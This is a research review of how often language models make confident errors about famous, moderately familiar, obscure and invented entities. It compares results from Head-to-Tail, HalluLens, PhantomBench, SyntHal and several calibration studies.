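| GPT-4 | 40.3 / 33.4 / 19.0 | 23.3 / 19.7 / 15.9 | 36.3 / 46.9 / 65.1 |
| ChatGPT | 29.4 / 21.9 / 9.5 | 17.2 / 14.6 / 10.5 | 53.3 / 63.5 / 80.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 16.2 / 13.2 / 6.1 | 30.3 / 33.0 / 38.6 | 53.5 / 53.8 / 55.4 |
| LLaMA (33B) | 26.0 / 19.8 / 8.8 | 72.8 / 78.7 / 88.6 | 1.3 / 1.5 / 2.6 |
| Vicuna (13B) | 14.0 / 8.8 / 4.7 | 55.0 / 62.8 / 70.0 | 31.0 / 28.4 / 25.3 |
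| Falcon-Instruct (7B) | 11.5 / 5.6 / 3.4 | 56.0 / 57.2 / 56.7 | 32.4 / 37.2 / 39.9 |

Accuracy fell from head to tail in all 16 models, while wrong answers increased in ten and decreased in five. Only Falcon-Instruct-7B gave the most wrong answers in the middle band, where they were half a percentage point more common than in the tail. With about 6,000 questions in each band, a difference that small could easily be chance.

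How often models abstain explains most of the variation. LLaMA-33B almost never said "unsure", so its wrong answers increased as its accuracy fell, as the rival view predicts. Llama 2 abstained about equally often in every popularity band, so its wrong answers increased in much the same way. Vicuna-13B even abstained less often on obscure entities than on popular ones.

GPT-4 attempted far fewer questions as the entities became less popular, answering 64% of the head questions, 53% of the middle ones and 35% of the tail ones. The error rate among its attempts was 37% for head and middle questions and 46% for tail questions. Wrong answers per question decreased at both steps because attempts fell faster than the error rate rose. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that can partly detect when it lacks an answer will be less likely to respond in those cases and so will hallucinate less.

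These rates also depend on the prompt. ChatGPT answered more often when the worked example in the prompt used the same template as the question. Its share of wrong answers rose from 17.2% to 24.7% for head entities and from 10.5% to 20.2% for tail entities, though the tail still had the fewest errors.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave more wrong answers about the head than about the middle. Much of the head is not famous, though, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the widely accepted part of the claim, that models make fewer errors about famous entities than about moderately familiar ones. People in film are scored by the total votes for the titles they are known for, so everyone known for a hit film scores highly, along with its stars. For example, one question from the most popular tenth of the film head asked when Debbi Datz-Pyle, known for *The Matrix*, had died. GPT-4 responded "unknown".

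The head for general-knowledge questions also contains more than 100,000 entities, many of which could be only moderately familiar. The error rate could therefore peak within the head, and three broad bands would not show it. GPT-4 answered 21.4% of questions wrong for the most popular tenth of the head, slightly below the 23.3% for the whole head. A peak lower in the head could explain this difference, but so could chance, because the top tenth contains only about 600 questions.

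### A middle peak in questions about films

ChatGPT's share of wrong answers about films and the people who made them was highest in the middle, at 16.6%, compared with 11.5% in the head and 11.8% in the tail. Pooling the four subject areas hides this peak.

| Band | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 51.3% | 11.5% | 37.2% | 18% |
| Middle | 46.4% | 16.6% | 37.0% | 26% |
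| Tail | 6.4% | 11.8% | 81.8% | 65% |

ChatGPT attempted the same share of questions about head and middle entities, but its answers were less accurate in the middle, so it made more errors there. In the tail, its attempts were wrong 2.5 times as often as in the middle, but it attempted only about 29% as many questions, so it made fewer errors per question asked. Errors should peak in the middle like this if the attempt rate stays high until entities become quite obscure.

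With about 1,000 film questions in each band, both differences are roughly three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The peak was less clear when Sun and colleagues rewrote the film questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences. ChatGPT's wrong answers then made up 8.9% of the total in the head, 14.3% in the middle and 12.6% in the tail. The middle still exceeded the head by a wide margin, but its lead over the tail fell from 4.8 points to 1.7, which could be due to chance.

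ChatGPT's error rate for books was also highest in the middle band (26.3%, 29.2% and 19.2% from head to tail), although the difference between the head and the middle could be due to chance. GPT-4 had a small middle peak for films (14.8%, 16.9% and 14.7%) but none for books. For academic and general-knowledge questions, both models made fewer errors in each successive band. These results show that a middle peak can occur among real entities, but they don't establish a general pattern. The models also date from 2023, and the "middle" films are all among the 5,000 or so most popular titles.

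### Refusals in a larger set of models

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) tested 13 later models on 5,000 short questions about Wikipedia articles, with 500 articles drawn from each of ten difficulty levels. The levels were based on harmonic centrality, which is higher for pages that can be reached from the rest of Wikipedia through few links. All the articles came from a collection marked as good quality, so even the subjects at the hardest level had carefully written articles.

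Bang and colleagues report errors as a share of the questions a model did not refuse. Multiplying that error rate by the share of all questions the model did not refuse gives errors per question asked.

| Model | Refused | Wrong among attempts | Wrong per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 27% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 48% | 8% |
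| Gemma-2-9B | 23% | 76% | 59% |

Llama-3.1-405B refused more often at the hardest level, but its error rate among the questions it attempted stayed fairly constant. It should therefore have made fewer errors per question on the most obscure articles than on better-known ones. GPT-4o rarely refused and made more errors on obscure articles, so its errors per question probably increased as popularity fell.

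Claude 3 Sonnet's errors per question are more likely to peak in the middle of the difficulty range. It refused more often at the hardest level, but the answers it gave there were wrong more often, so the peak could be at any level. Bang and colleagues describe these trends in words and a graph, and their overall figures for each model can't show where any peak lies.

How often a model abstains also depends on what the question asks for. Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of these short questions but abstained on 31% of the requests for an overview in *KGHaluBench*. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 23% and 3%. The entities differed too, but a model can probably find something to write more easily when asked for 200 words about someone than when asked a question with a one-word answer. Confident errors could therefore peak at different levels of familiarity for the two kinds of question, even in the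 same model.

### Questions chosen because models miss them

Many recent question sets are deliberately difficult, which makes them poorly suited to comparing entities of different popularity. OpenAI designed SimpleQA to challenge leading models, and GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) started one of its question sets with topics that interest many users, then kept only the questions that were hard for models. Jackson and colleagues also tested their questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was difficult enough.

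Such filtering removes most questions about famous entities, because models usually answer them correctly. The few that remain are unusually hard, so errors about famous entities look much more common than they are. In the following invented example, researchers write 1,000 questions for each level of familiarity and keep only those that an earlier model fails to answer correctly. They then test a newer model, which makes all its confident errors on questions that the earlier model also missed.

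| Entities | Questions kept | Newer model's confident errors | Error rate on all 1,000 questions | Error rate on questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 50 | 30 | 3% | 60% |
| Moderately familiar | 600 | 300 | 30% | 50% |
| Rare | 900 | 200 | 20% | 22% |

The newer model's confident errors are most common for moderately familiar entities on the full set, but on the filtered set they are most common for famous entities and become steadily less common as familiarity falls. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so sorting a filtered set by popularity would not recover the true pattern. Researchers would also need to know how many questions the filter removed from each popularity band and how the newer model would have answered them.

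Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 questions about famous entities have a wrong reference answer. A model that knows the facts will appear to fail all ten, so the filter will keep them, and they will make up a fifth of the 50 remaining questions. Later models that answer these questions correctly will then seem to make confident errors about famous entities. Wrong reference answers in SimpleQA were one reason for creating *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a corrected selection of 1,000 of its questions.

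Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue more broadly that common ways of testing models obscure how they handle rare facts. Even without filtering, an overall score obscures this because it averages over whatever mix of popular and obscure subjects the test set contains.

The filter in the example keeps questions that the earlier model declined to answer as well as those it got wrong. A filter that kept only the questions it got wrong would select those most likely to draw a confident guess. If the earlier model usually abstained on obscure entities, this filter would keep few questions about them. The set would then consist mainly of questions about entities on which that model had been confidently wrong, and a newer model with similar training would probably make many of the same errors.

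## Do models answer more readily about half-known entities than about invented ones?

The direct test of the claim compares how often a model answers questions about invented entities, where every answer is an error, with how often it answers wrongly about moderately familiar ones. Ideally, both groups would get the same questions and grading. Several recent studies measure how often models answer questions about invented entities, but they seldom measure errors about moderately familiar ones in the same way.

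### Models that almost never decline

A model that answers every question gets every question about invented entities wrong, so no other group of entities can have a higher error rate. Brzezinka's first study of Polish models, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2026), tested four models that answer almost every question. They belong to the Bielik family, built primarily for Polish, and have 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters. In each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka chose 42 famous entities, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones with plausible Polish names.

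He checked for refusals only in the athletes domain, using five sampled answers per athlete from each model, or 2,520 in all. A language model reviewed every answer and found two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedge. Each model gave 210 answers about invented athletes. Even if all three exceptions came from one model and concerned invented athletes, more than 98% of that model's answers about them were confident errors, so its rate of confident errors could be at most 1.4 percentage points higher for obscure athletes.

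The models did better on famous athletes. Under a strict standard, the smallest model got none of the 42 fully right and the largest got 19. Under a softer standard based on key facts, they got 6 and 33 right. The largest model therefore got 21% to 55% of the famous athletes wrong, depending on the standard, and nearly all of the invented ones.

The accuracy figures are imprecise because they come from small groups in a single-author preprint. But only two of the 2,520 answers were refusals, so the models were clearly willing to answer. If every unhedged answer counts as confident, confident errors should also be most common for invented names among the eleven models in Brzezinka's later study that did not refuse on their own.

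### How readily other models answer about invented names

Other models decline much more often, but their rates vary widely. Bang and colleagues tested the 13 models in *HalluLens* on two sets of invented entities. For the first set, they recombined words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines into names such as "Penapis lusitanica". They made 2,000 names in each of the four domains and checked them against the databases the words came from.

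For the second set, language models made up 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. Two models proposed names and a third combined them, and the three rotated roles. The researchers kept only names that returned no match in a web search.

The prompts were open-ended requests, such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, labeled whether each response treated the entity as real. Its labels matched those of human judges on about 95% of 440 responses.

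Llama-3.1-405B treated 11.48% of the recombined names as real, Llama-3.3-70B 66.86% and Mistral-7B 94.74%. For the names written by language models, the rates were 2.28%, 14.77% and 77.98%, respectively. All 13 models accepted fewer of the model-written names than of the recombined ones.

Acceptance rates also varied between domains within the recombined set. GPT-4o accepted 22% of the invented medicines but 91% of the invented bacteria. The two Gemma models accepted no invented medicines because they declined to give information about any medicine, real or not. Excluding medicines raises Gemma-2-9B's acceptance rate from 59% to 78%. A model can therefore have a low acceptance rate because it generally declines to discuss a subject, even if it can't distinguish real names from invented ones.

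Not every accepted name led to a confident error. A Claude model described the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could confidently provide. The judge counts such an answer as acceptance, so these acceptance rates overstate confident errors for models that often qualify their answers.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses a larger test of 62,411 invented concepts. Jung and Gonen created technical terms by replacing half the words in a real term with other words or blends, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They created names of events and works by joining a common pattern to a distinctive phrase from another name, as in "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They discarded any term or name that appeared verbatim in a version of the Dolma corpus with more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

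They ran six models on the full set and 15 others on smaller subsets. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response abstained, which included expressing enough doubt, asking for context, pointing out a problem or answering a corrected version of the question. Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain on 7.3% of questions, Qwen 2.5 7B on 9.1%, Mistral 7B on 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%.

Four models appear in both studies. The table shows how often each treated an invented entity as real. Of Jung and Gonen's questions, it includes only those about what a concept is or means, which most resemble the open requests in *HalluLens*.

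| Model | Model-written names, Bang and colleagues | Recombined names, Bang and colleagues | Meaning questions, Jung and Gonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 64% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 59% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% | 95% | 51% |

Qwen2.5-7B answered about 11% of the invented entities in one test and 64% in another. Different judging standards may explain part of the gap, but the kind of name also matters, because the rates differ between the first two columns even though both come from the same judge. So a model has no single attempt rate for invented entities, and whether it makes more errors about them than about moderately familiar ones could depend on which invented names the researchers use.

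### Questions that assume the entity exists

Models reject an invented concept more often when asked directly whether it exists. The six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full set failed to abstain on an average of 16.2% of questions about existence and 33.4% of questions about meaning. Averaging their results for the other two kinds of question gives 22% for dates and 29% for places.

The difference was much larger for GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before answering. At its low reasoning setting, it accepted 5% of the invented events and works in one subset as real. When asked where they were or had taken place, it did not abstain on 80% of them. A model can therefore reject an invented name when asked whether it exists and still make up details about it when asked something else.

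One question asked for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", which never happened. Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral 7B described a collision involving a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. Both answers repeated the question's assumption that there was a crash.

Models can also make errors when they abstain. Qwen 3 8B replied that the crash did not appear to be well documented, but then described a Delta plane grounded by a train derailment near Atlanta's airport. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found that 17% contained false information about related subjects. Measures that treat every abstention as error-free therefore slightly understate the errors that invented names cause.

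Larger models were not consistently more cautious. On questions about the meaning of invented terms, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model failed to abstain 26% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter one 51% of the time. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate mostly fell with size up to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain on 35% of the same questions.

Models trained on medical or legal text offer a rough test of whether familiarity with a field's vocabulary makes a model more likely to answer questions about invented terms. BioMistral failed to abstain on 76% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 67% for the general model it was built on. The legal model SaulLM failed to abstain on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its base model. But MedGemma failed to abstain on 47% of the medical questions, compared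 with 90% for the general Gemma model. Specialised training changes more than vocabulary, so these results don't isolate the effect of familiarity, but they show that more exposure to a field doesn't always make a model answer more readily.

### The effect of the requested fact

The kind of fact requested also affects how often a model answers. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* using SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about invented subjects. The set covers 15 kinds of fact, such as a person's father, a company's chief executive or a landmark's country, with 200 subjects for each. The main tests used four models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters.

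Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled any response that gave a specific value, even a hedged one, as a hallucination. Its labels matched a manual check of 200 responses in every case. Llama-3.1-8B answered 20.5% of the questions and refused the rest. Two Mistral models, with 24 billion and 123 billion parameters, answered 64% and 68%.

Lu and colleagues argue that models answer more readily when they can get from a subject to a plausible answer by a simple rule. They test this with linear maps like those in Merullo and colleagues' work on training frequency. For each kind of fact, they fit a map that predicts the internal vector for an answer, o, from the vector for its subject, s:

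$$\hat{o} = Ws + b$$

They fit the map on three-quarters of the real subject–answer pairs, then use the remaining quarter to calculate a linearity score:

$$\Delta\cos = \text{mean}\bigl[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\bigr]$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the score measures how much closer the map brings the subject's vector to the direction of the true answer. The score was 0.94 for the country of a landmark and 0.62 for the chief executive of a company.

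Across the 15 kinds of fact, this score correlated with the share of invented subjects that the models gave answers about, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84 in the four models. For example, one model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. A map from landmarks to countries can produce a country even for a landmark that does not exist.

A simpler explanation is that some questions have few possible answers. A model can guess a country or a constellation much more easily than a chief executive's name. When Lu and colleagues controlled for the effective number of answers, the link with linearity remained positive but was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant under five other controls for how concentrated the possible answers were. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a difference between kinds of fact than for a particular mechanism.

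For real subjects, the same score was linked to higher accuracy among the questions that models answered, which could affect where confident errors peak. Compared with questions about fathers or chief executives, models tend to answer questions about countries more often when the subject is invented and to get them right more often when it is real. Errors on country questions should therefore shift towards invented subjects. A peak among moderately familiar entities should be more likely on questions about fathers or chief executives, unless models also refuse those much more often when the subject is real.

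Lu and colleagues also examined real subjects that models probably recognised without knowing the requested fact. For example, when asked who the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father was, a model answered "Salomon Menuhin", of whom there is no public record. Across the four models, they collected 13,960 responses labelled as hallucinations because they didn't match the recorded answer. About 81% were plausible answers of the right type, such as the wrong country when the question asked for a country.

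These results confirm that models give wrong but plausible answers about real subjects. They don't show whether models do so more often than they do about invented ones, because the analyses exclude refusals. Lu and colleagues leave them out because a model may refuse either when it doesn't recognise the subject or when it lacks the fact. Some answers counted as errors may also be correct, since a company can change its chief executive and a person can have several occupations.

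### The effect of instructions

The main SyntHal test used a system prompt that required answers to be a single short phrase, which probably encouraged guessing. Without the prompt, models answered less often, and Llama-3.1-8B gave only a few answers about the invented subjects.

Lu and colleagues then told the models to answer only if they knew the answer and otherwise to respond "I don't know". Most of the models answered none or almost none of the questions. So for at least some models, a one-sentence instruction can nearly eliminate confident errors about invented entities.

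Any remaining errors about moderately familiar entities would then exceed those about invented ones. Lu and colleagues report the effect of these instructions only for invented subjects, but *Head-to-Tail* suggests that errors about real entities can survive similar ones. In that study, GPT-4 could say "unsure" but still answered 16% to 23% of the questions wrongly, depending on popularity. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

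### Errors about real and invented subjects in the same models

*HalluLens* allows a rough version of the direct test because its 13 models also received 5,000 short questions about real Wikipedia articles. The share of these questions that each model answered wrongly is 100% minus the shares it refused and answered correctly. The other two columns give the share of invented entities that the model treated as real.

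| Model | Wrong answers about real subjects | Model-written names accepted | Recombined names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 7% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18% | 7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 15% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 78% | 95% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 75% | 76% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59% | 21% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 55% | 21% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 34% | 64% |
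| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 11% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19% | 10% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 24% | 13% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 19% | 66% |

Eleven of the models made more errors about real subjects than about the model-written names, usually by a wide margin. The two Mistral models, which rarely refused anything, were the exceptions. The first column is an average across ten levels of difficulty, from well-connected articles to obscure ones, so if it is higher than the rate for invented names, the rate for at least one level must be higher too.

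Nine models made clearly more errors about the recombined names than about real subjects, two did about equally badly on both, and only the two Qwen models made clearly more errors about real subjects. The same models' results therefore support the claim when the invented entities are bookshops and festivals, but mostly contradict it when they are species and medicines.

One reason may be that the recombined names are closer to half-known than to unseen. A model may have seen "lusitanica" in the names of many real species, and the two-word Latin form alone makes it easy to write that something "is a species in the genus Penapis". But the two sets also differ in subject matter, so the results can't separate the effect of familiar words from the effect of asking about species and medicines.

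The questions about real subjects also asked for one short fact, while those about invented ones invited a description. Models probably answer open requests more readily, as the results from *KGHaluBench* suggest, so the figures in both columns for invented names might have been lower if those questions had been short too. This makes the result for model-written names more convincing and the result for recombined names less convincing.

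Many of the short questions also asked for a minor detail about a well-documented subject, such as where a survey of critics ranked the film *Honeyland* among the best foreign films of 2019. A model can have learned a lot about the film without having learned its rank. Errors on such questions support the idea that models answer when they recognise a name but lack the fact, but not the idea that the entity itself must be moderately familiar.

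The averages also can't show at which level of difficulty errors peaked. GPT-4o's errors were probably most common for the most obscure articles. Llama-3.1-405B's were probably more common for better-known articles, where its error rate would far exceed the 2% for model-written names. The claim predicts that these errors would become less common again for the best-known articles, but there is no sign that they did.

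### Real concepts of known frequency

Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with rare real ones, which had no more than 15 matches in Dolma, and common real ones, which had at least 500. Each group contained about 1,000 terms and between 1,000 and 1,200 names of events, works and places. They tested eight models, including OLMo-7B, which was trained on the same version of Dolma.

With four kinds of question and two sets of concepts, this gave 64 abstention rates for each frequency group. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those for rare concepts, but at only 0.322 with those for common ones. When they abstained, most models also responded similarly to rare and invented concepts, for example by admitting uncertainty or guessing that there was a typo. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed but said a date or place did not apply.

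Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests. If models do treat both alike, they must start attempting answers more often somewhere above 15 matches. This would fit the first half of the claim, that models answer more readily once they have seen an entity often enough to recognise it.

But the two abstention rates can be correlated without being similar. Suppose that in three settings, models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of questions about invented concepts, and on 60%, 40% and 20% of questions about rare ones. The rates are perfectly correlated, but in every setting the models answer 30 percentage points more of the questions about rare concepts.

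The comparison also has no group between "rare" and "common", where an entity mentioned 200 times, like Stan Coveleski in the earlier example, would fall. And the judge recorded only whether a model abstained, not whether its answers about real concepts were correct. A rise in attempts above 15 matches would produce more confident errors only if accuracy did not rise fast enough to offset it.

The invented names may also have been easier to reject than real rare ones. Two people rated samples of both on a five-point scale for how specific they seemed. Among events and works, the invented names averaged 2.64 and the rare real ones 3.62. Names such as "Hama Battle of Fort" may be odd enough for a model to reject. For technical terms, the ratings did not differ significantly.

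Brzezinka's second study has a more suitable range of entities. He divided 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians into ten bands by Wikipedia page views and added 240 invented names. Every question about a person used the wording "Who is ...? Answer in one sentence", and those about places used a close equivalent. Each band has only 30 entities per domain, so a refusal rate of 50% in one of these groups would have a standard error of about nine percentage points.

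The greater difficulty is that only Gemma-4-12B refuses. In a separate experiment on the entities from the first study, before Brzezinka altered its internal activity, it appears to have refused 24% of questions about well-known entities and 73% of those about unknown ones. It therefore answered more readily about entities it knew, as the claim requires. But answering more often is not enough to make confident errors peak at moderately familiar entities. If the model answers 27% of questions about unseen entities, all wrongly, and 50% of questions about moderately familiar ones, then more than 54% of its answers about the moderately familiar entities must be wrong for confident errors to be more common there.

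### Places of middling frequency

Bang and colleagues found a peak at middle frequencies, but they measured the frequency of a place named in the prompt. They sorted cities and countries into low, middle and high groups by how often their names occur in Google's collection of digitised books. Language models then invented businesses in those cities and events in those countries. This part of the test used 1,800 invented names, or about 600 per group if evenly divided.

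The paper's appendix reports that models accepted invented entities most often when the place had medium frequency, but its main text reports that they did so least often. Both passages give the same explanation. A model can recognise that it lacks knowledge of a little-known place, and it may know enough about a well-known one to tell that the business does not exist. For places in between, it is uncertain and refuses less. This explanation fits only the appendix, so "lowest" in the main text is probably a slip. The same part of the paper also says that models generally accepted model-written names more often than recombined ones, although its results show the opposite for all 13 models.

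Bang and colleagues discuss the pattern as an average for each group, but they do not say how large the difference was or which models showed it.

Even a large peak would suggest only that a moderately familiar setting makes a model more willing to accept an unseen entity. It would not show that models answer more readily about half-known entities, because a made-up bookshop is equally unseen whether its city is famous or obscure. The two effects would be related, since in both the model responds to something it recognises but lacks the fact it needs.

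The places also differ in ways other than familiarity. A web search is less likely to find every small business in an obscure town, so some of the supposedly invented ones there might exist. Models may also have learned to answer differently about different countries. Bang and colleagues used each place with several invented names, so a few unusual cities or countries could influence the average for their group of places.

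## Does confidence fall as fast as accuracy when entities get rarer?

A model that seldom declines to answer can still make confident errors most often about moderately familiar entities, but only if its confidence falls fast enough as entities get rarer.

Suppose a model is right about 95% of famous entities, 50% of moderately familiar ones and 10% of rare ones, and its mean confidence is 97%, 85% and 80% respectively. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 2 points to 35 and then to 70. If mean confidence about rare entities were 30% instead, their gap would be 20 points, and the gap would be widest for moderately familiar entities. Comparing only famous and rare entities would show a wider gap for the rare ones in both cases, so it would not distinguish the two patterns.

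### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced two measures of confidence that researchers still use. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, which it is trained to predict from the question alone. If the question is where Stan Coveleski was born, P(True) applies to a particular answer, such as "Scranton", while P(IK) applies before the model has named any town.

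"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that its largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. P(True), a model's estimate of the probability that a given answer is correct, became more accurate when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, worked well on the kinds of question used to train it and partly generalized to new kinds, but was less well calibrated on those.

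These results showed that models have usable information about their own accuracy. But Kadavath and colleagues did not sort the questions by how popular their subjects were, so they did not test whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy when entities get rarer.

### Calibration on PopQA

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten confidence measures on 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo families. The test questions came from four sets, with 1,000 from each. The table compares SciQ, a set of science questions, with PopQA, which contains many obscure subjects. AUROC shows how well each measure ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

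| Confidence measure | ECE on SciQ | ECE on PopQA | AUROC on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| P(IK) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Accuracy was nearly 50 percentage points lower on PopQA than on SciQ, while the expected calibration error (ECE) for stated confidence was 46 points higher. If the models were overconfident at nearly every confidence level on both sets, ECE is about equal to mean confidence minus accuracy, so mean stated confidence would have been only about four points lower on PopQA. This estimate is rough, and the two sets differ in subject matter as well as popularity, but it suggests that stated confidence fell far less than accuracy.

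On PopQA, models also gave their answers too high a probability, but a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 84% of the time. The probability therefore tended to be lower when a model was wrong, but not by enough.

P(IK) had a much lower ECE, partly because it uses a small classifier that Xia and colleagues trained on PopQA questions. Such a classifier can learn that accuracy on PopQA is low without learning which questions a model will get wrong. In a simulation, they showed that giving every question the same confidence, equal to average accuracy, produces an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.50. One of their real measures, based on attention patterns inside the models, had similar results, with an ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.61.

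P(IK) did better, with an AUROC of 0.82. A model's internal state at the end of the question therefore contained considerable information about whether the answer would be right, but the model's stated confidence reflected little of it. These figures are averages over all of PopQA, so we can't tell from them whether the gap was widest for moderately popular subjects or for obscure ones.

### Overconfidence about better-documented facts

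Models can be overconfident about facts that are not especially rare. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, used 7,731 facts from BEAR, a test whose creators chose facts common enough to appear in training text outside Wikipedia. For each fact, they gave a model several complete statements, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They calculated the log-likelihood of each statement, ℓ, and converted it to a confidence:

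$$c_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The model's answer is the statement with the highest confidence. Modest differences in log-likelihood can produce high confidence. With two options, for example, a difference of 2 gives the preferred one a confidence of 88%.

Kissling and colleagues measured calibration with a variant of expected calibration error that puts the same number of answers in each bin. The error ranged from 0.08 to 0.40 among 17 models that generate text one token at a time, and from 0.40 to 0.59 among eight that fill in missing words. Most of the models were overconfident.

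Asking about each fact in five wordings and averaging the confidence in the chosen answer greatly improved calibration. Wordings that led to a different answer counted as zero, so if a model chose Afghanistan under three of the five wordings, each time with 90% confidence, the average would be 54%. This method reduced calibration error to between 0.02 and 0.13 in the 17 text-generating models.

A single wording can therefore make a model look sure of an answer that it would change if someone rephrased the question. If answers about less familiar entities change more often, averaging over wordings would make confidence fall faster as familiarity decreases. Kissling and colleagues did not divide their facts by popularity, so their results don't show whether this happens.

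### Recommendations for users with obscure tastes

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) compared confidence at two levels of popularity, though the models recommended items rather than answering factual questions. Mistral Large, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were each given a user's 30 most recent interactions with a catalogue. They recommended ten more items and stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. A recommendation counted as a hit if the item was in the catalogue, whether or not it suited the user.

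Hit rates were 97% to 99% for films on MovieLens, 61% to 88% for businesses on Yelp and 39% to 51% for toys and games on Amazon. Mean confidence stayed between 67% and 86% for every model on every catalogue. All four models were therefore underconfident about films and overconfident about toys and games.

Ravikumar also grouped users by the popularity of an item they had chosen but that was hidden from the models. On Amazon, the models made fewer hits when the hidden item was in the less popular half of the catalogue. The last column below adds the hit rate to the ECE. This sum equals the mean confidence if a model was overconfident at every confidence level, as all four were on Amazon overall.

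| Model | Popularity of hidden item | Hit rate | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | More popular half | 52.1% | 0.342 | 86% |
| Mistral Large | Less popular half | 28.2% | 0.588 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | More popular half | 50.0% | 0.238 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Less popular half | 40.0% | 0.349 | 75% |

Mistral's hit rate fell by 24 points while its confidence barely changed. Expected calibration error (ECE) also rose for Llama, from 0.331 to 0.496, and for GPT-OSS, from 0.418 to 0.571. These results support the view that models are most overconfident about rare entities. But the comparison has only two groups, so overconfidence could be even greater for entities of intermediate rarity.

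The less popular group was also small. Mistral's overall hit rate on Amazon was 50.7%, so this group must have supplied only about 6% of Mistral's recommendations, which corresponds to roughly 18 of the 300 users. Mistral's drop is still large enough to be fairly convincing, but Claude's ten-point drop is less certain.

The results for Yelp are less clear. ECE was higher in the less popular half for three models and slightly lower for Llama. But three of the four models were underconfident on Yelp overall, so a higher ECE could reflect more underconfidence.

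Recommending items differs from answering factual questions, which limits how far these results bear on the claim. A model can choose which items to recommend, whereas a question about Coveleski fixes the subject. An item counted as a miss may be a real toy that Amazon's catalogue doesn't list. The popularity groups are also based on the hidden item rather than the recommended ones, so they measure only indirectly how familiar a user's tastes are.

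It is also possible, as Ravikumar suggests, that the models were rating how good the recommendation was in general rather than whether the item was in the catalogue. When a revised prompt directed the models to the Yelp catalogue, both models' hit rates rose. Llama's mean confidence also rose, from 75% to 86%, but Claude's fell from 67% to 53%.

Stated confidence was a poor guide to which items existed. When Ravikumar discarded the least confident recommendations at several cut-offs, the share of items outside the catalogue never fell by more than 1.65 percentage points.

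### Self-rated knowledge of bacteria

In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues looked more directly at whether models rate their knowledge higher for better-known entities. They asked models to rate their knowledge of thousands of real bacterial species as limited, moderate or extensive, then compared the ratings with the number of Google results for each species.

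The models varied widely. The best-aligned models' ratings of their own knowledge closely followed each species' web presence, while poorly aligned models' ratings tended to be too high for obscure species or too low for well-documented ones. Some models' confidence therefore falls as entities become rarer.

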